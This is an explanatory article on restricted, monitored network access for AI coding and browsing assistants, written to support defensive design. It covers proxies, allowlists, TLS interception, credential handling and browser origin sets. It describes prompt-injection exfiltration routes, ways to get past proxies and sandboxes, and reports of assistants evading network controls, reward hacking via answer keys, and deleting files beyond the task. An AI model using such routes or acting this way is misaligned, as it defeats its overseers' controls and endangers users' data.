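# Limited and monitored internet access for AI assistants that operate a computer

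## What a limited, monitored internet connection is

An AI assistant that operates a computer runs commands, edits files and uses a browser. Many of its tasks need the internet, so whoever sets it up has to decide how much access to provide. A limited, monitored connection restricts where the assistant can connect and what the connection can carry, and it leaves all traffic open to inspection. It is a middle option between unrestricted browsing, which allows any kind of request to any public site, and no network access. AI developers now use such connections in products and in the environments where they train and test models. The underlying problem, how to use a program without letting it pass your data to anyone else, dates from at least 1973.

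### One repair job, three connections

Suppose a developer asks an assistant to repair a program that crashes on start-up. The program crashes because it needs a package (ready-made code that other programmers publish) for reading spreadsheets, and that package is not installed on the machine. The assistant works inside a sandbox, which is an enclosed computing environment. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces the sandbox's limits, whatever the assistant tries.

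With no network, the install command fails. The assistant can search the disk for a copy of the package, write its own spreadsheet reader (slow, and probably worse), or report that it is stuck. An operator who expects the need can install packages beforehand. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training a model, describes sandboxes that are set up under one network policy and switch to a different one before the assistant's first command. Advance setup doesn't help here, because the missing package was the bug and nobody knew about it.

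With unrestricted browsing, the assistant can download the package in seconds. If the new version then throws an error, the assistant can search for the message, find a forum thread where someone had the same problem, and apply the fix. But nothing limits it to those tasks. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, the engineering blogger simedw points out that an assistant that can install the packages it needs can also send its user's secrets to a random server.

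On a restricted connection, the install request first goes to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that every request must pass through and that can allow, block or record it. The proxy checks the destination against an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations, and blocks anything not on it. The package registry, the public site that hosts such code, is on the list, so the download goes through. The download may be a stored copy, a page or package saved earlier and served from an index or mirror. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes routing registry requests to internal mirrors, although some of its traffic still reaches the outside sites.

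When the assistant hits an unusual error, it can't look for an answer on a forum that is not on the list of allowed sites. In the test environment of *Permission Denied* (2026), the proxy allows 205 domains from a standard developer list and answers requests for blocked sites with only a 403, the web's code for a refusal. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* sends the reason along with the code, so that tools fail at once instead of hanging. In both cases, the assistant has to work from the package's own documentation or ask the developer. The restriction therefore makes the assistant less useful, because tasks occasionally go unfinished and others take extra time, money and human attention.

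### What a request contains

A request is a message from the assistant's computer to a server. It has an address, a method, extra lines called headers, and sometimes a body.

| Part | In the repair job | Legible on the way, if the connection uses encryption? |
|---|---|---|
| Domain (the site's name in the address) | The package registry | Usually |
| Path (the rest of the address) | Which package, which version | No |
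| Method (what the request is for) | GET, to fetch; POST would submit something | No |
| Headers | The name of the installing program; elsewhere, often a password or key | No |
| Body (the content) | Empty; in a POST it could hold a whole file | No |

The last column matters because nearly all web traffic is encrypted with a standard called TLS, so that only the two ends of a connection can read it. This protects bank details from thieves, but it also prevents a supervisor from reading what an assistant sends. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which presents a system for controlling what coding assistants do, gives an example close to the repair job. At the level of the operating system, installing a package and sending private data to an attacker's server both appear as a connection to some numeric address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Telling them apart requires the request's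 domain, method, full address and body. A proxy can read these only by acting as one of the two ends, so that it can decrypt each request, read it, and encrypt it again before sending it on.

A GET request is meant to fetch data, but it can also send data out, because the assistant composes the address and the server receives whatever text the assistant put in the path. Data exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it, therefore doesn't need a POST request or an upload form. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) counts any web request as a possible way to leak data, including one that only loads an image, and even a link that the assistant offers for the user to click.

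### Narrow and overseeable

Two properties describe a restricted connection, and people often run them together.

A connection is *narrow* to the extent that it limits destinations, operations and the amount of information sent. Destinations are the sites it can reach. Operations are what a request may do there: download a package, say, but not publish one. The amount of information is the least intuitive of these, and it helps to put a number on it. Channel capacity is the most information, in bits, that a connection could carry out in a given number of requests. If the assistant can only choose from a fixed set of *M* permitted requests, and it makes *n* of them, then there are *M*ⁿ possible sequences, and the choice of sequence can carry at most *n* × log₂ *M* bits. With 1,000 permitted pages and 50 requests that comes to about 498 bits, or 62 bytes, enough for a few passwords. Now let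 the assistant write the address itself, 2,000 characters long with 64 possible symbols in each place. A single request then carries up to 12,000 bits, which is 1,500 characters of somebody's private text. Both connections might lead to the same one site. (The sum ignores anything that the timing of the requests could signal.)

A connection is *overseeable* to the extent that a reviewer can see, understand and stop the traffic on it. The reviewer may be a person or a reviewer model (a second AI model that judges a proposed action before it runs). A reviewer who has only the encrypted bytes can't see what is being sent. One who sees a large compressed file going out, but doesn't know what is in it, can't understand the traffic. A reviewer who gets a clear record the next morning is too late to stop what it describes.

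A connection can be limited without being monitored, and vice versa. An encrypted link to a single site, for example, is limited, but a monitor can't read what passes through it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes SplitBench, a system for running coding tests on AI assistants, in which no environment has a direct route to the internet and each task declares the domains it may reach. Its proxy checks where a connection goes but not what it carries, so allowing a domain opens the whole service behind it, as the paper acknowledges. Even if the only allowed domain is a code-hosting site, the assistant can download a library from it or upload the user's files to it, and the proxy's records of the two will look much alike.

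The proxy in *Avalon-M1* reads the contents of each encrypted request. It also has an audit mode, which logs the requests its rules would have refused but lets them through. In this mode, an operator could read everything and the assistant could still reach everything, so the connection would be visible but broad. Adding a stop button would make it overseeable on paper. In practice, the reviewer would have to judge requests to any site on earth, and of the three requirements for oversight, understanding would fail first.

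Limiting a connection and monitoring it are separate, but each makes the other easier. A limited connection carries fewer kinds of request for a monitor to understand, and many limits can only be enforced by reading the traffic. For example, a proxy can't allow downloads from a site while forbidding uploads to it unless it can read the HTTP method of each request.

### How it differs from other safeguards

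Most assistants need at least one network connection, because the AI model behind them usually runs on its provider's servers. Anthropic, which makes the coding assistant Claude Code, warns in its documentation that the user's prompts and the files the assistant reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox. SplitBench sends this traffic through a separate relay, which by default forwards only requests for the model's output. When people say that an assistant has "no internet", they often mean that it has only this connection, to a provider they have decided to trust.

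Training a model to behave well changes how often the assistant attempts something harmful, whereas a restricted connection changes what happens when it does. Willison argues against relying on the model's conduct, or on products that claim to filter out attacks. The same model may respond differently to the same text on two occasions, an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways, and in web security a defence that catches 95% of attacks is considered a failure. His argument is strongest when someone is actively looking for the remaining 5%. Training is still useful for reducing ordinary mistakes. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017), which concerns much more powerful systems, describes containment as a tool for testing systems safely while researchers work on better-behaved ones, and says it is not a long-term solution to AI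 safety.

Reading the logs afterwards is not enough to protect data. The computer scientist Butler Lampson (1973) pointed out in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* that a customer can tell when a program does its job badly, because the answer is wrong, but a program that leaks the customer's data generally leaves no sign. A log provides that sign and helps an operator write better rules for next time, but only after the data has gone.

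### The two dangers

One danger is that an outsider could steer the assistant. Language models take instructions in ordinary text, and they can't reliably tell their user's instructions from those in a web page, an email or a code comment. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in content the assistant reads, to make it act for a person other than its user. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also mixes trusted commands with untrusted text. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to talk the model into something. In the repair job, the hidden text could be in the documentation of the spreadsheet package, and the developer would never see it.

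The other danger is that an assistant exceeds its instructions without an outsider prompting it, by misjudging what the task allows. In August 2026, Willison gave the examples of deleting the wrong files and clearing a live database. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that an assistant on an open connection can also harm outside systems through what it does there, or just through the number of requests it makes. The report adds a concern specific to training, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a model might find an answer key on the open web.

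A restricted connection limits what a fooled or mistaken assistant can do outside the sandbox and what it can hand over. It doesn't make the assistant harder to fool or stop it from wrongly deleting files inside the sandbox. Willison worries more about injected instructions than about accidents. In the same post, he noted how effective the leading models had proved at getting through firewalls when they believed the instruction came from a credible source.

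### The lethal trifecta

For the outsider's attack, there is a simple test of whether a given assistant is exposed. Willison calls it the lethal trifecta, after three capabilities that are ordinary on their own:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data off

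If an assistant has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data to the outside, anyone who gets text in front of it can use it to steal that data. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, and the outside connection lets the assistant send the data out. The developer's assistant meets all three conditions. It can read the source code and any passwords in the project folder, it reads documentation written by strangers, and on an unrestricted connection it can send a request anywhere.

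This particular attack fails if the assistant lacks any one of the three capabilities, but it usually needs two of them to do its work. It has to see the code to repair it, and it has to read outside material to learn how the spreadsheet package works. Willison therefore regards the ability to send data out as the easiest of the three to restrict without making the assistant much less useful. Past fixes support his view. In 2025 he listed seventeen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. He reported that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route out, which left the models as suggestible as before.

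The trifecta is a test for data theft through injected instructions, though people sometimes apply it more broadly. An assistant can also do harm without accessing private data or reading hostile text, for example by flooding a public server with requests or publishing a half-finished package under its user's name. Limits on operations address that kind of harm. An allowlist alone may reduce the third capability without removing it, since, as simedw points out, data can still leave through the destinations an operator allows.

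### Confinement and the AI box

The idea of a limited, monitored internet connection goes back to Lampson's paper. He imagined a customer who runs a program that someone else owns and fears that it will pass the customer's data back to its owner. He called preventing this the confinement problem. He wanted any program to be unable to leak data once confined, but he did not promise that every program that works when free would still work in confinement. Even in this early version, confinement could make a program less useful.

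The obvious rule is total isolation, which forbids the confined program to call any other program. Lampson thought this sufficient but "quite impractical", because even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak data and would have to be forbidden too. He instead sorted leaks into three types. Some go through storage that another program can read later. Others go through covert channels, which were not meant for communication, such as the program's effect on how busy the machine is. The rest go through legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's use. The program's owner has to receive a copy of the bill, and the program could encode the customer's data in it. Restricting the bill's format cuts the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes far more drastic measures. For covert channels that are impractical to close, he suggested limiting their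 capacity and accepting the leak that remains. A web request to an allowed site is much like the bill, because the work requires sending it and it can carry extra data.

The idea of boxing an AI developed separately, among people thinking about machines cleverer than their makers. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credits the engineer Eric Drexler with proposing that people confine such machines and examine their results before using them, a plan Vinge thought unworkable. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set out the standard version, in which the AI runs on sealed hardware with a single text channel to the programmers. To test the objection that the machine would talk its way out, he role-played the AI against a human gatekeeper. Under his rules, the AI player could not claim a win merely by obtaining "input-only" internet access that could send arbitrary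 GET requests, though he wrote that a real AI could obviously use such a fetch-only connection to escape.

Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, brought the two lines together under the name "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) gives a formal definition taken from both, under which a contained machine's outputs must neither encode nor entail classified information. The requirement not to encode it is hard to meet, because an output can look innocent and still carry a message to someone who knows how to read it.

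In 2017 Babcock and colleagues treated boxing, containment and confinement as one subject and approached it as security engineers. They explained that unplugging the machine from the network is not enough, even in a laboratory, because it doesn't protect the monitoring systems or the integrity of the tests from the AI under study. They proposed light, medium and heavy grades of containment because more security generally means less convenience. They also worried that a researcher with work to finish would reach the limits of what a container allowed and break something essential to get around it.

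## Sending all traffic through one checkpoint

An allowlist doesn't work if the assistant's computer can reach the internet by another route. Engineers who build restricted connections therefore remove every route but one before writing the rules for the one that remains.

### Telling and enforcing

The easiest way to restrict an assistant is through its instructions. In the repair job, the developer could tell the assistant that it may download packages from the registry and must not connect to anything else. A well-trained model would usually follow this instruction. But the instruction is just more text in the model's input, so a prompt injection can contradict it, and a model that misjudges the task can act as if it doesn't apply.

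The assistant can also break the instruction without knowing it. Packages often include a set-up script that the install command runs, and that script can open connections the assistant doesn't know about. Checking the command beforehand can miss these connections too, because Claude Code's permission rules allow or block a command based on its text. Anthropic explains that the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to the running process, so they hold even when a permitted command does something its name doesn't suggest.

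Computer security researchers call the stronger arrangement complete mediation, one of the design principles for protecting information that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed in 1975. It requires a system to check every access to every object against the rules, including during start-up and recovery. Here the objects are servers on the internet, and an access is a request. *Who Grades the Agent?* summarises the position of Christodorescu and colleagues, who apply the principle to AI assistants. They argue that designers must treat the model as untrusted and let the surrounding system enforce complete mediation, least privilege (no more access than the job needs) and protection of the enforcing parts against tampering.

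Network limits depend on file limits to protect them from tampering. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced Claude Code's sandbox, argues that each kind of limit needs the other. If an attacker takes control of an assistant that has file limits but an open network, the assistant can send out any private keys it can read. If the assistant has network limits but can write to any file, it can change the system around it to regain network access. Claude Code's sandbox therefore refuses writes to the files that hold its own settings, even inside folders where the assistant may otherwise write freely.

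### The path of one request

In the repair job, the request to download the spreadsheet package takes this path:

1. The installer has no route of its own. On Linux, Claude Code runs each command in a separate network namespace, a private set of network connections that in this case leads nowhere. The one opening is a socket, a channel between two programs on the same machine, and the proxy is at the other end.
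2. The installer gives the proxy the registry's host name. The proxy compares it with the allowlist.
3. The proxy looks up the numeric address behind the name and checks that too.
4. If both checks pass, the proxy opens a connection to the registry and passes data in both directions. Otherwise it refuses, and the assistant sees which host it couldn't reach.

The installer finds the proxy through environment variables, which are settings that a program can read when it starts. Some programs ignore these variables, and because there is no other route to the internet, they get no network access at all. This is inconvenient but safe. In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, most database drivers and the remote-login tool ssh ignore the variables, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. The network test ping and HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol, also fail because the proxy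 handles only the older type of connection (TCP).

The third step checks the address because a domain name's owner can point it at any address, including one on the developer's own machine or office network. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused an allowed name that leads only to local addresses, such as the machine itself or the internal address where a cloud server looks up information about itself. The proxy still connects to an allowed name on a private office network.

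Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, has a stricter check. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its proxy also blocks private networks by default, even for names on the allowlist, and it blocks any name whose lookup fails or times out. OpenAI calls the check best-effort, since it reduces but does not eliminate the risk of an attacker using name lookups to get past the proxy. It advises anyone who expects such attacks to add controls at a lower layer of the network.

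### Four builds

Claude Code and Codex both run on a developer's own computer and use much the same sandboxing tools. On a Mac they use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandboxing system, and on Linux they use bubblewrap, which creates sandboxes without administrator rights. They differ mainly in their defaults. Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Its allowlist is empty at first, and the user or a reviewer model decides whether to allow each new domain. Codex starts with its sandbox on and no network access for commands.

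Codex has separate switches for network access and the proxy, and they are easy to misread. The proxy applies the operator's rules only when both are on. If only the proxy is on, the network stays off. If only network access is on, commands can reach the internet directly and without restriction. A developer who turns on only network access to get a failed install working has therefore gone from no network to unrestricted access. The proxy's default is sensible by comparison, since it allows no domains until some are listed.

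A large training run involves too many task attempts for people to answer permission prompts. Reflection, the company behind the Beam model, generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a network component attached to every sandbox. It takes in the raw packets that programs send, works out which connection they belong to, and opens a new connection on the program's behalf only if the policy allows it. Because it works on packets, it doesn't rely on programs reading a proxy setting. Permitted traffic is labelled with its sandbox's identity and sent to a service shared by the whole cluster, which routes requests, keeps copies of common downloads, and logs each request by sandbox.

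Reflection also kept the network rules separate from the technology that isolates the sandboxes. This helped when some tasks didn't run properly under gVisor, software that stands in for the Linux kernel. Reflection moved those tasks to small virtual machines, and the network component works the same way with both.

SplitBench, the system for running coding tests, keeps its relay for model traffic and its proxy for everything else in separate containers. A task with no allowed domains gets only the relay. Firewall rules on the host machine stop the relay and the proxy from reaching that machine or any private network, even if an attacker has taken them over. This precaution is reasonable because, in July 2026, assistants that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got past their network controls.

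### What the proxy can read

If a proxy leaves encryption intact, it can see the host name and little else. The installer sends the proxy the name of the host, and the proxy opens the connection and passes along bytes that it can count and time but can't read.

Even the host name comes from the program making the request, which could supply a false one. Encrypted connections usually include the name again, in readable form, when they begin. SplitBench's proxy compares the two names and refuses the connection if they differ. Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks connections based on the requested name without inspecting the encrypted connection, and Anthropic acknowledges that code inside the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach hosts outside the allowlist.

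To read more, the proxy has to intercept the connection. Every computer keeps a list of certificate authorities, organisations whose signatures it accepts as proof of a website's identity. The operator creates a new authority and adds it to the list inside the sandbox. When the installer tries to connect to the registry, the proxy responds instead, using a certificate signed by the new authority. The installer accepts the certificate and sends its encrypted request to the proxy, which can decrypt and read the whole request before passing it on to the real registry.

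Intercepting traffic lets a proxy enforce finer rules. *network proxy*, a documentation file for Codex's proxy, describes a limited mode that allows only GET and two other methods for retrieving information. The proxy blocks a connection if it can't decrypt it to check the method.

A proxy can decrypt a request without checking its contents. Claude Code has an experimental option to decrypt traffic so that the proxy can insert passwords, but the option doesn't filter contents. Anthropic tells users who want that filtering to supply their own proxy. That proxy then has to do all the checking, because Claude Code's domain lists and address check no longer apply to the traffic it handles.

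| System | What removes the direct route | Where the checks run | Can it read encrypted requests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Bubblewrap or Seatbelt | A proxy on the user's machine | With an experimental option or the user's own proxy |
| Codex | Bubblewrap or Seatbelt | An optional proxy on the user's machine | Yes, and limited mode depends on it |
| Beam | A network component for each sandbox | That component, then a shared service | Yes |
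| SplitBench | A private network for each environment | A relay for model traffic, a proxy for the rest | The proxy can't |

### The price of interception

Some programs fail behind an intercepting proxy. Reflection had to add its certificate authority to the operating system's list and to the separate lists that some programming languages keep, then configure the common package managers to use it. Each application with its own list needed further work. A program that uses strict certificate pinning accepts only one particular certificate for its server. It can't work through interception at all, because pinning is meant to detect substitute certificates like the proxy's.

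Operators may be tempted to make exceptions for incompatible programs. On a Mac, several common command-line tools, including the one for managing GitHub projects, may fail their certificate checks inside Claude Code's sandbox even without interception. Anthropic suggests running such tools outside the sandbox, where they have the user's full access. Operators with an intercepting proxy can instead turn on a setting called `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation`, which also gives up some enforcement.

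The proxy reduces privacy because it holds traffic in readable form. If the assistant is signed in to a user's email, that traffic includes the session key that keeps the user logged in and every message the assistant opens, many from people who never agreed to monitoring. Logging request bodies would create a permanent store of secrets that somebody has to guard. OpenAI advises Codex users to leave prompt text out of their monitoring logs unless their policy explicitly permits storing it, because prompts can contain source code and sensitive data. Request bodies can contain the same material.

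The certificate authority's private key also needs protection, because anyone who steals it can impersonate any website to a computer that trusts the authority. For custom proxies, Anthropic advises installing the certificate inside the sandbox, so that the user's own browser does not trust it.

The privacy risk of decrypting traffic depends on what is in the sandbox. A disposable training environment holds nobody's mail, so the main burden of interception for Reflection was engineering time. An assistant that does errands in its user's accounts is a much harder case, because the traffic most worth inspecting is also the most private. SplitBench does not decrypt traffic. It acknowledges that checking individual requests would limit a task more closely to what it needs to do on each permitted site, but this would mean inspecting encrypted traffic inside a component that everything else has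 to trust.

### Programs that start other programs

A command that an assistant runs usually starts other programs. An install command, for example, starts a downloader, which may start a compiler, which may run the package's own script. In both Claude Code and Codex, the network limits pass down to every program that a command starts, so the package's script can reach the internet only through the same checkpoint as the installer.

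Exceptions pass down in the same way. Claude Code lets users name commands that run outside the sandbox, and Anthropic warns against naming one that runs a script from the project folder. The assistant can edit that script to include any code and then run it with the user's full access.

### When a check fails

A designer has to choose what happens when a system can't complete a check. A system that fails closed blocks the request, while one that fails open lets it through. Codex, for example, fails closed when a name lookup fails.

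If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, because a component is missing or the platform doesn't support it, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. A setting makes it exit instead. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the assistant may ask to run it again outside. Usually the user or a reviewer model decides, but if the user has already approved that type of command, the retry runs without a prompt. Another setting turns off these retries. Both defaults make sense for a developer who is watching the screen and wants the work to continue. For unattended work, they break complete mediation during start-up and recovery, which Saltzer and Schroeder meant it to cover, so an operator should change both.

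Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which can wrap any program, is stricter. It will not start if its settings file is empty, unreadable or invalid. If there is no settings file in the usual place, it starts with the network blocked.

### Keeping credentials outside

A proxy can also hold the assistant's passwords and keys, so the assistant never has them. In SplitBench, the relay adds the model provider's key to each outgoing request, so the assistant can use the model but cannot copy the key, lose it or try it elsewhere.

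Claude Code's cloud version does the same for git, the standard tool for tracking and sharing changes to code. Inside the sandbox, git logs in to a proxy with a credential made for that purpose. The proxy checks the operation, for example by confirming that the assistant is sending changes only to the branch it was set up to work on. It then attaches the real token and contacts GitHub.

On a user's own machine, Claude Code can mask a credential. Commands in the sandbox get a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real value on requests to approved hosts. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to do this. If decryption is off, the placeholder reaches the server unchanged and the login fails, but the credential isn't exposed. The user can name the hosts that may receive the credential; otherwise, the proxy will include it in requests to any host on the allowlist.

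The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex instead limits when secrets are available. A set-up phase can use the network and the configured secrets, and the system removes the secrets before the assistant begins work. This suits a password needed only to download private packages, but not one the assistant needs to log in to a service halfway through the job.

Keeping a credential outside the sandbox prevents its theft but not its misuse. If a prompt injection takes over the assistant, the assistant can still send requests through the proxy, and the proxy will authenticate them. The check on git branches limits this misuse because it covers what the assistant does with the token as well as where the token goes.

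By default, commands in Claude Code's local sandbox can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Claude Code hides only the credential files that the user lists. Anthropic's current documentation describes the sandbox as a way to reduce risk that falls short of complete isolation, although the 2025 announcement claimed that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated".

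### Testing before work starts

A misconfigured sandbox can look just like a working one, because ordinary commands succeed in both. Anthropic warns users of its sandbox runtime that a clean start doesn't prove their settings loaded. To check that the restrictions work, the operator has to try something the sandbox should block.

A test of the sandbox has to run under the same restrictions as the assistant's commands. In Claude Code, commands that the user types usually run outside the sandbox, so Anthropic supplies short test commands that the user can ask the assistant to run, such as one that tries to create a file in a forbidden folder. If the assistant then asks to retry outside the sandbox, the user should decline, because a retry there wouldn't test the sandbox. Codex has a command that runs any program the user chooses inside its sandbox and, on a Mac, can log what the sandbox blocked.

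For the repair job, three attempts would test most of the setup. A download from the registry should succeed. Without this test, a broken network connection could be mistaken for a secure sandbox. A request to a site off the list should fail with the proxy's refusal. A connection that ignores the proxy settings should fail too, and only this attempt can detect a route around the proxy.

### Tools that the model provider runs

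Some providers offer web search or code execution as part of the model service. The assistant includes the search in its request to the model, the provider's computers run it, and the results come back with the model's reply. A proxy at the edge of the sandbox handles this as ordinary traffic to the provider, which has to be on the allowlist for the assistant to work. The search leaves from the provider's network, so the operator's allowlist doesn't apply to it and the proxy's log doesn't record the sites involved. A proxy that reads only host names can't distinguish requests that include a search from those that don't, since both go to the same address.

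By default, SplitBench's relay forwards only requests for the model's output, which disables provider-run search and code execution. This default also blocks file storage on the provider's side, where one test run could leave material for another. If an operator turns the tools back on, the network policy doesn't cover what those tools do.

By default, the search tool in OpenAI's Codex returns stored copies of pages from an index that OpenAI maintains. A setting separate from the network switches controls whether it may fetch live pages. Stored copies reduce the assistant's exposure to pages that an attacker has just planted, though OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted. When a user runs Codex with full access, the loosest setting for commands, search also switches to live pages unless the user chooses otherwise.

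### Tools outside a command-level sandbox

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers the commands the assistant runs and the programs those commands start, but not Claude Code itself. The built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. Hooks, which are commands the user has set to run automatically at certain moments, have the user's full access. So do local MCP servers, which are helper programs that give the assistant extra tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol.

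In the repair job, the sandbox may stop a command from downloading a forum page that isn't on the allowlist, but the page-fetching tool can still open the page if its own rules permit. When a user allows the tool to visit a domain, Claude Code also opens that domain to sandboxed commands. Removing a domain from the sandbox's allowlist doesn't affect the tool, however, so that list alone doesn't show everywhere the assistant can go.

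Screen control is a larger gap. When the assistant opens applications and operates them as a person would, it works on the user's actual desktop, where approval for each application replaces the sandbox. A browser it opens this way uses the desktop's own connection.

An operator can address this problem by running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, so that traffic from the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers goes through the same checkpoint. Anthropic considers the command-level sandbox insufficient by itself for fully unattended work. The wider boundary takes some setup, because the operator must now allow the domains that Claude Code itself needs, beginning with the model provider's. Because that domain must stay open, the boundary doesn't block searches that the provider runs.

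## Choosing which sites the assistant may reach

Once all traffic passes through one checkpoint, the operator has to decide which destinations to allow. The operator can use the same rules for all jobs, set new rules for each job, or change the rules for each stage of a job.

| Approach | Who sets the destinations, and when | Jobs it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed allowlist | The operator or the product's maker, before any job | Work whose needs repeat, such as programming, where one job uses much the same package registries as the next |
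| Task set | The author of the task beforehand, or a component that judges relevance as the job goes on | Varied work, such as shopping, where no list could hold every shop but each errand needs only a few |
| Access by phase | The operator, with a switch at a set point in the job | Jobs that need the internet to collect materials and can finish without it |

### Fixed lists and their presets

The cloud version of Codex, which runs on OpenAI's computers, gives the assistant no internet access unless the developer turns it on. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three presets for which domains the assistant may then reach. "None" is an empty list of allowed domains. "Common dependencies" allows 71 domains that programmers often use to download and build software. "All" allows every domain. Developers can add their own domains to "None" or "Common dependencies". OpenAI offers the presets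 because finding the right domains by hand can take some trial and error.

Most of the 71 domains on the list are ones a programmer would expect, such as the registries for Python and JavaScript packages and the download sites of Linux distributions. But the list also includes google.com, microsoft.com and azure.com. How many sites the assistant can reach through those three entries depends on whether a rule for a domain also covers its subdomains, the sites whose names end in that domain.

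For the proxy in the local version of Codex, OpenAI spells this out:

- A plain name, such as `example.com`, covers that one host.
- With `*.` in front of the name, the rule covers the subdomains and leaves out the parent domain.
- With `**.` in front, it covers the parent domain as well.
- A single `*` opens every public host except those that another rule denies.

The same entry can have a different effect in other products. GitHub, the code-hosting site, says the firewall for its coding assistant, Copilot, treats a plain domain as also allowing every subdomain. An operator who copies a list from Codex to Copilot therefore lets the assistant reach more sites.

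Products also differ in how they resolve conflicting rules. In Codex, a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. An operator can allow `*.example.com` and deny `uploads.example.com`, but can't deny the whole domain and make an exception for one host. Docker's sandboxes, described in its *Network policies*, give priority to the most specific rule, so that exception works there. Codex's approach is safer when several people edit a list, because nobody can undo a colleague's denial by adding a narrower permission.

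Docker's names for its two network modes are misleading because they reverse the usual meanings. Its "allowlist mode" permits every destination except those an operator blocks, while its "denylist mode" blocks every destination except those an operator allows. New Docker sandboxes start in allowlist mode with only private and local addresses blocked, so an operator who wants to permit only listed sites has to switch to denylist mode.

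Claude Code on the web, the cloud version of Anthropic's assistant, has four levels of internet access: None, Trusted, Full and Custom. Trusted is the default. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* gives its list of allowed sites, whose roughly 200 entries cover code-hosting sites, package registries, Linux distributions, cloud platforms and services that monitor running software. *Permission Denied* adapted its 205-domain test list from this one. Custom lets users specify their own domains, with or without the default list.

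The Trusted list has nearly three times as many entries as the Codex list, but it isn't three times as broad, because it often lists a site's subdomains separately where the Codex list gives only the parent domain. A few of its entries matter more than the number of entries. For example, `*.amazonaws.com` and `*.googleapis.com` cover services where any Amazon or Google customer can store data, so an operator who allows them is trusting many strangers.

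Even the None access level allows some connections. Claude Code still connects to Anthropic's model, and GitHub traffic goes through its own proxy at every level. If the user turns on connectors, which link the assistant to outside services, their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers and doesn't need an entry on the list.

### Keeping a list up to date

A short initial list of allowed sites will block things the assistant needs. Copilot's firewall reports each blocked request, with the address and the command that tried to reach it, in the pull request where the assistant submits its changes for review. NVIDIA's sandbox, OpenShell, also logs the program and the reason for the refusal. NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* recommends that the operator set a first policy, then repeatedly watch for refusals, add what is missing and check that the new version has loaded. The sandbox keeps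 running throughout.

Building the list of allowed sites from blocked requests is practical, but somebody needs to judge each refusal. An operator who adds every blocked host will end up allowing every site the assistant tried to reach, including any that a prompt injection sent it to.

Organisations also have to decide who may edit the list. Copilot lets an organisation's owners add entries for all its repositories (a repository stores a project's code) and stop individual repositories from adding their own. Claude Code on the web lets administrators share a ready-made environment, but members can still create others with different lists.

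### Sets chosen for each task

If a task's author knows which sites the task needs, the list can be part of it. SplitBench, for example, has one list of domains per test. *SkillsBench* (2026), another set of tests for AI assistants, requires each task to declare one of three settings: no network, public access or an allowlist. An empty allowlist is an error, so an author can't choose that setting and forget to fill it in. In GitHub's *Network Permissions*, which covers automated jobs that run an assistant on a repository, an author can write `node` to allow the sites that JavaScript projects use, without looking up each domain.

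Nobody can list the allowed sites in advance for a task that requires the assistant to find them as it works. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The assistant has to choose the recipe site and perhaps the shop. The user may also be logged in to a bank and an email account in the same browser, so an attacker who plants instructions on the recipe page could try to direct the assistant to either account.

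Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Google's answer, which it calls Agent Origin Sets. An origin is the browser's unit for keeping sites apart. It consists of the protocol, the host name and the port, so a shop and a bank are always different origins. Chrome already stops one origin's pages from reading another's data, but an assistant that can read and act on both could carry data between them. The design therefore keeps two sets of origins for each session:

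- *Read-only* origins, whose content the assistant may take in.
- *Read-writable* origins, where it may also click and type.

In the grocery example, the recipe site would be read-only and the shop read-writable. The user's bank would be in neither set. The browser can withhold from the model any content that comes from an origin outside the sets, even if it is only part of a page. If the recipe page contains an advert in a frame from an unrelated origin, the model doesn't receive the advert. The assistant can pass on what it has read only to the origins where it may write. This limits any leak to a few relevant sites but doesn't rule out leaks, because one of those sites could be a dishonest shop.

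The planner, the model that works out what to do next, can propose new origins but can't add them itself, although it can draw on pages that the user explicitly shared. A separate gating function decides whether each proposed origin is relevant to the user's task. When the planner tries to visit a new origin, or a page tries to send the browser to one, a version of Chrome's reviewer model checks the move before it happens. Chrome also allows an address composed by the model only if that address is already public.

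The gate's decision must not depend on content from the web. The planner has to read pages to do its job, so an attacker can plant text there, such as a claim that the order can't go through without a visit to some "delivery partner". If the gate read the same page, that claim might lead it to approve the visit. Google therefore keeps untrusted web content away from the gating functions. This protection is incomplete, because a planner that has read the attacker's text can still propose the attacker's site, and the gate then has to recognise the site as irrelevant with less information than the planner had.

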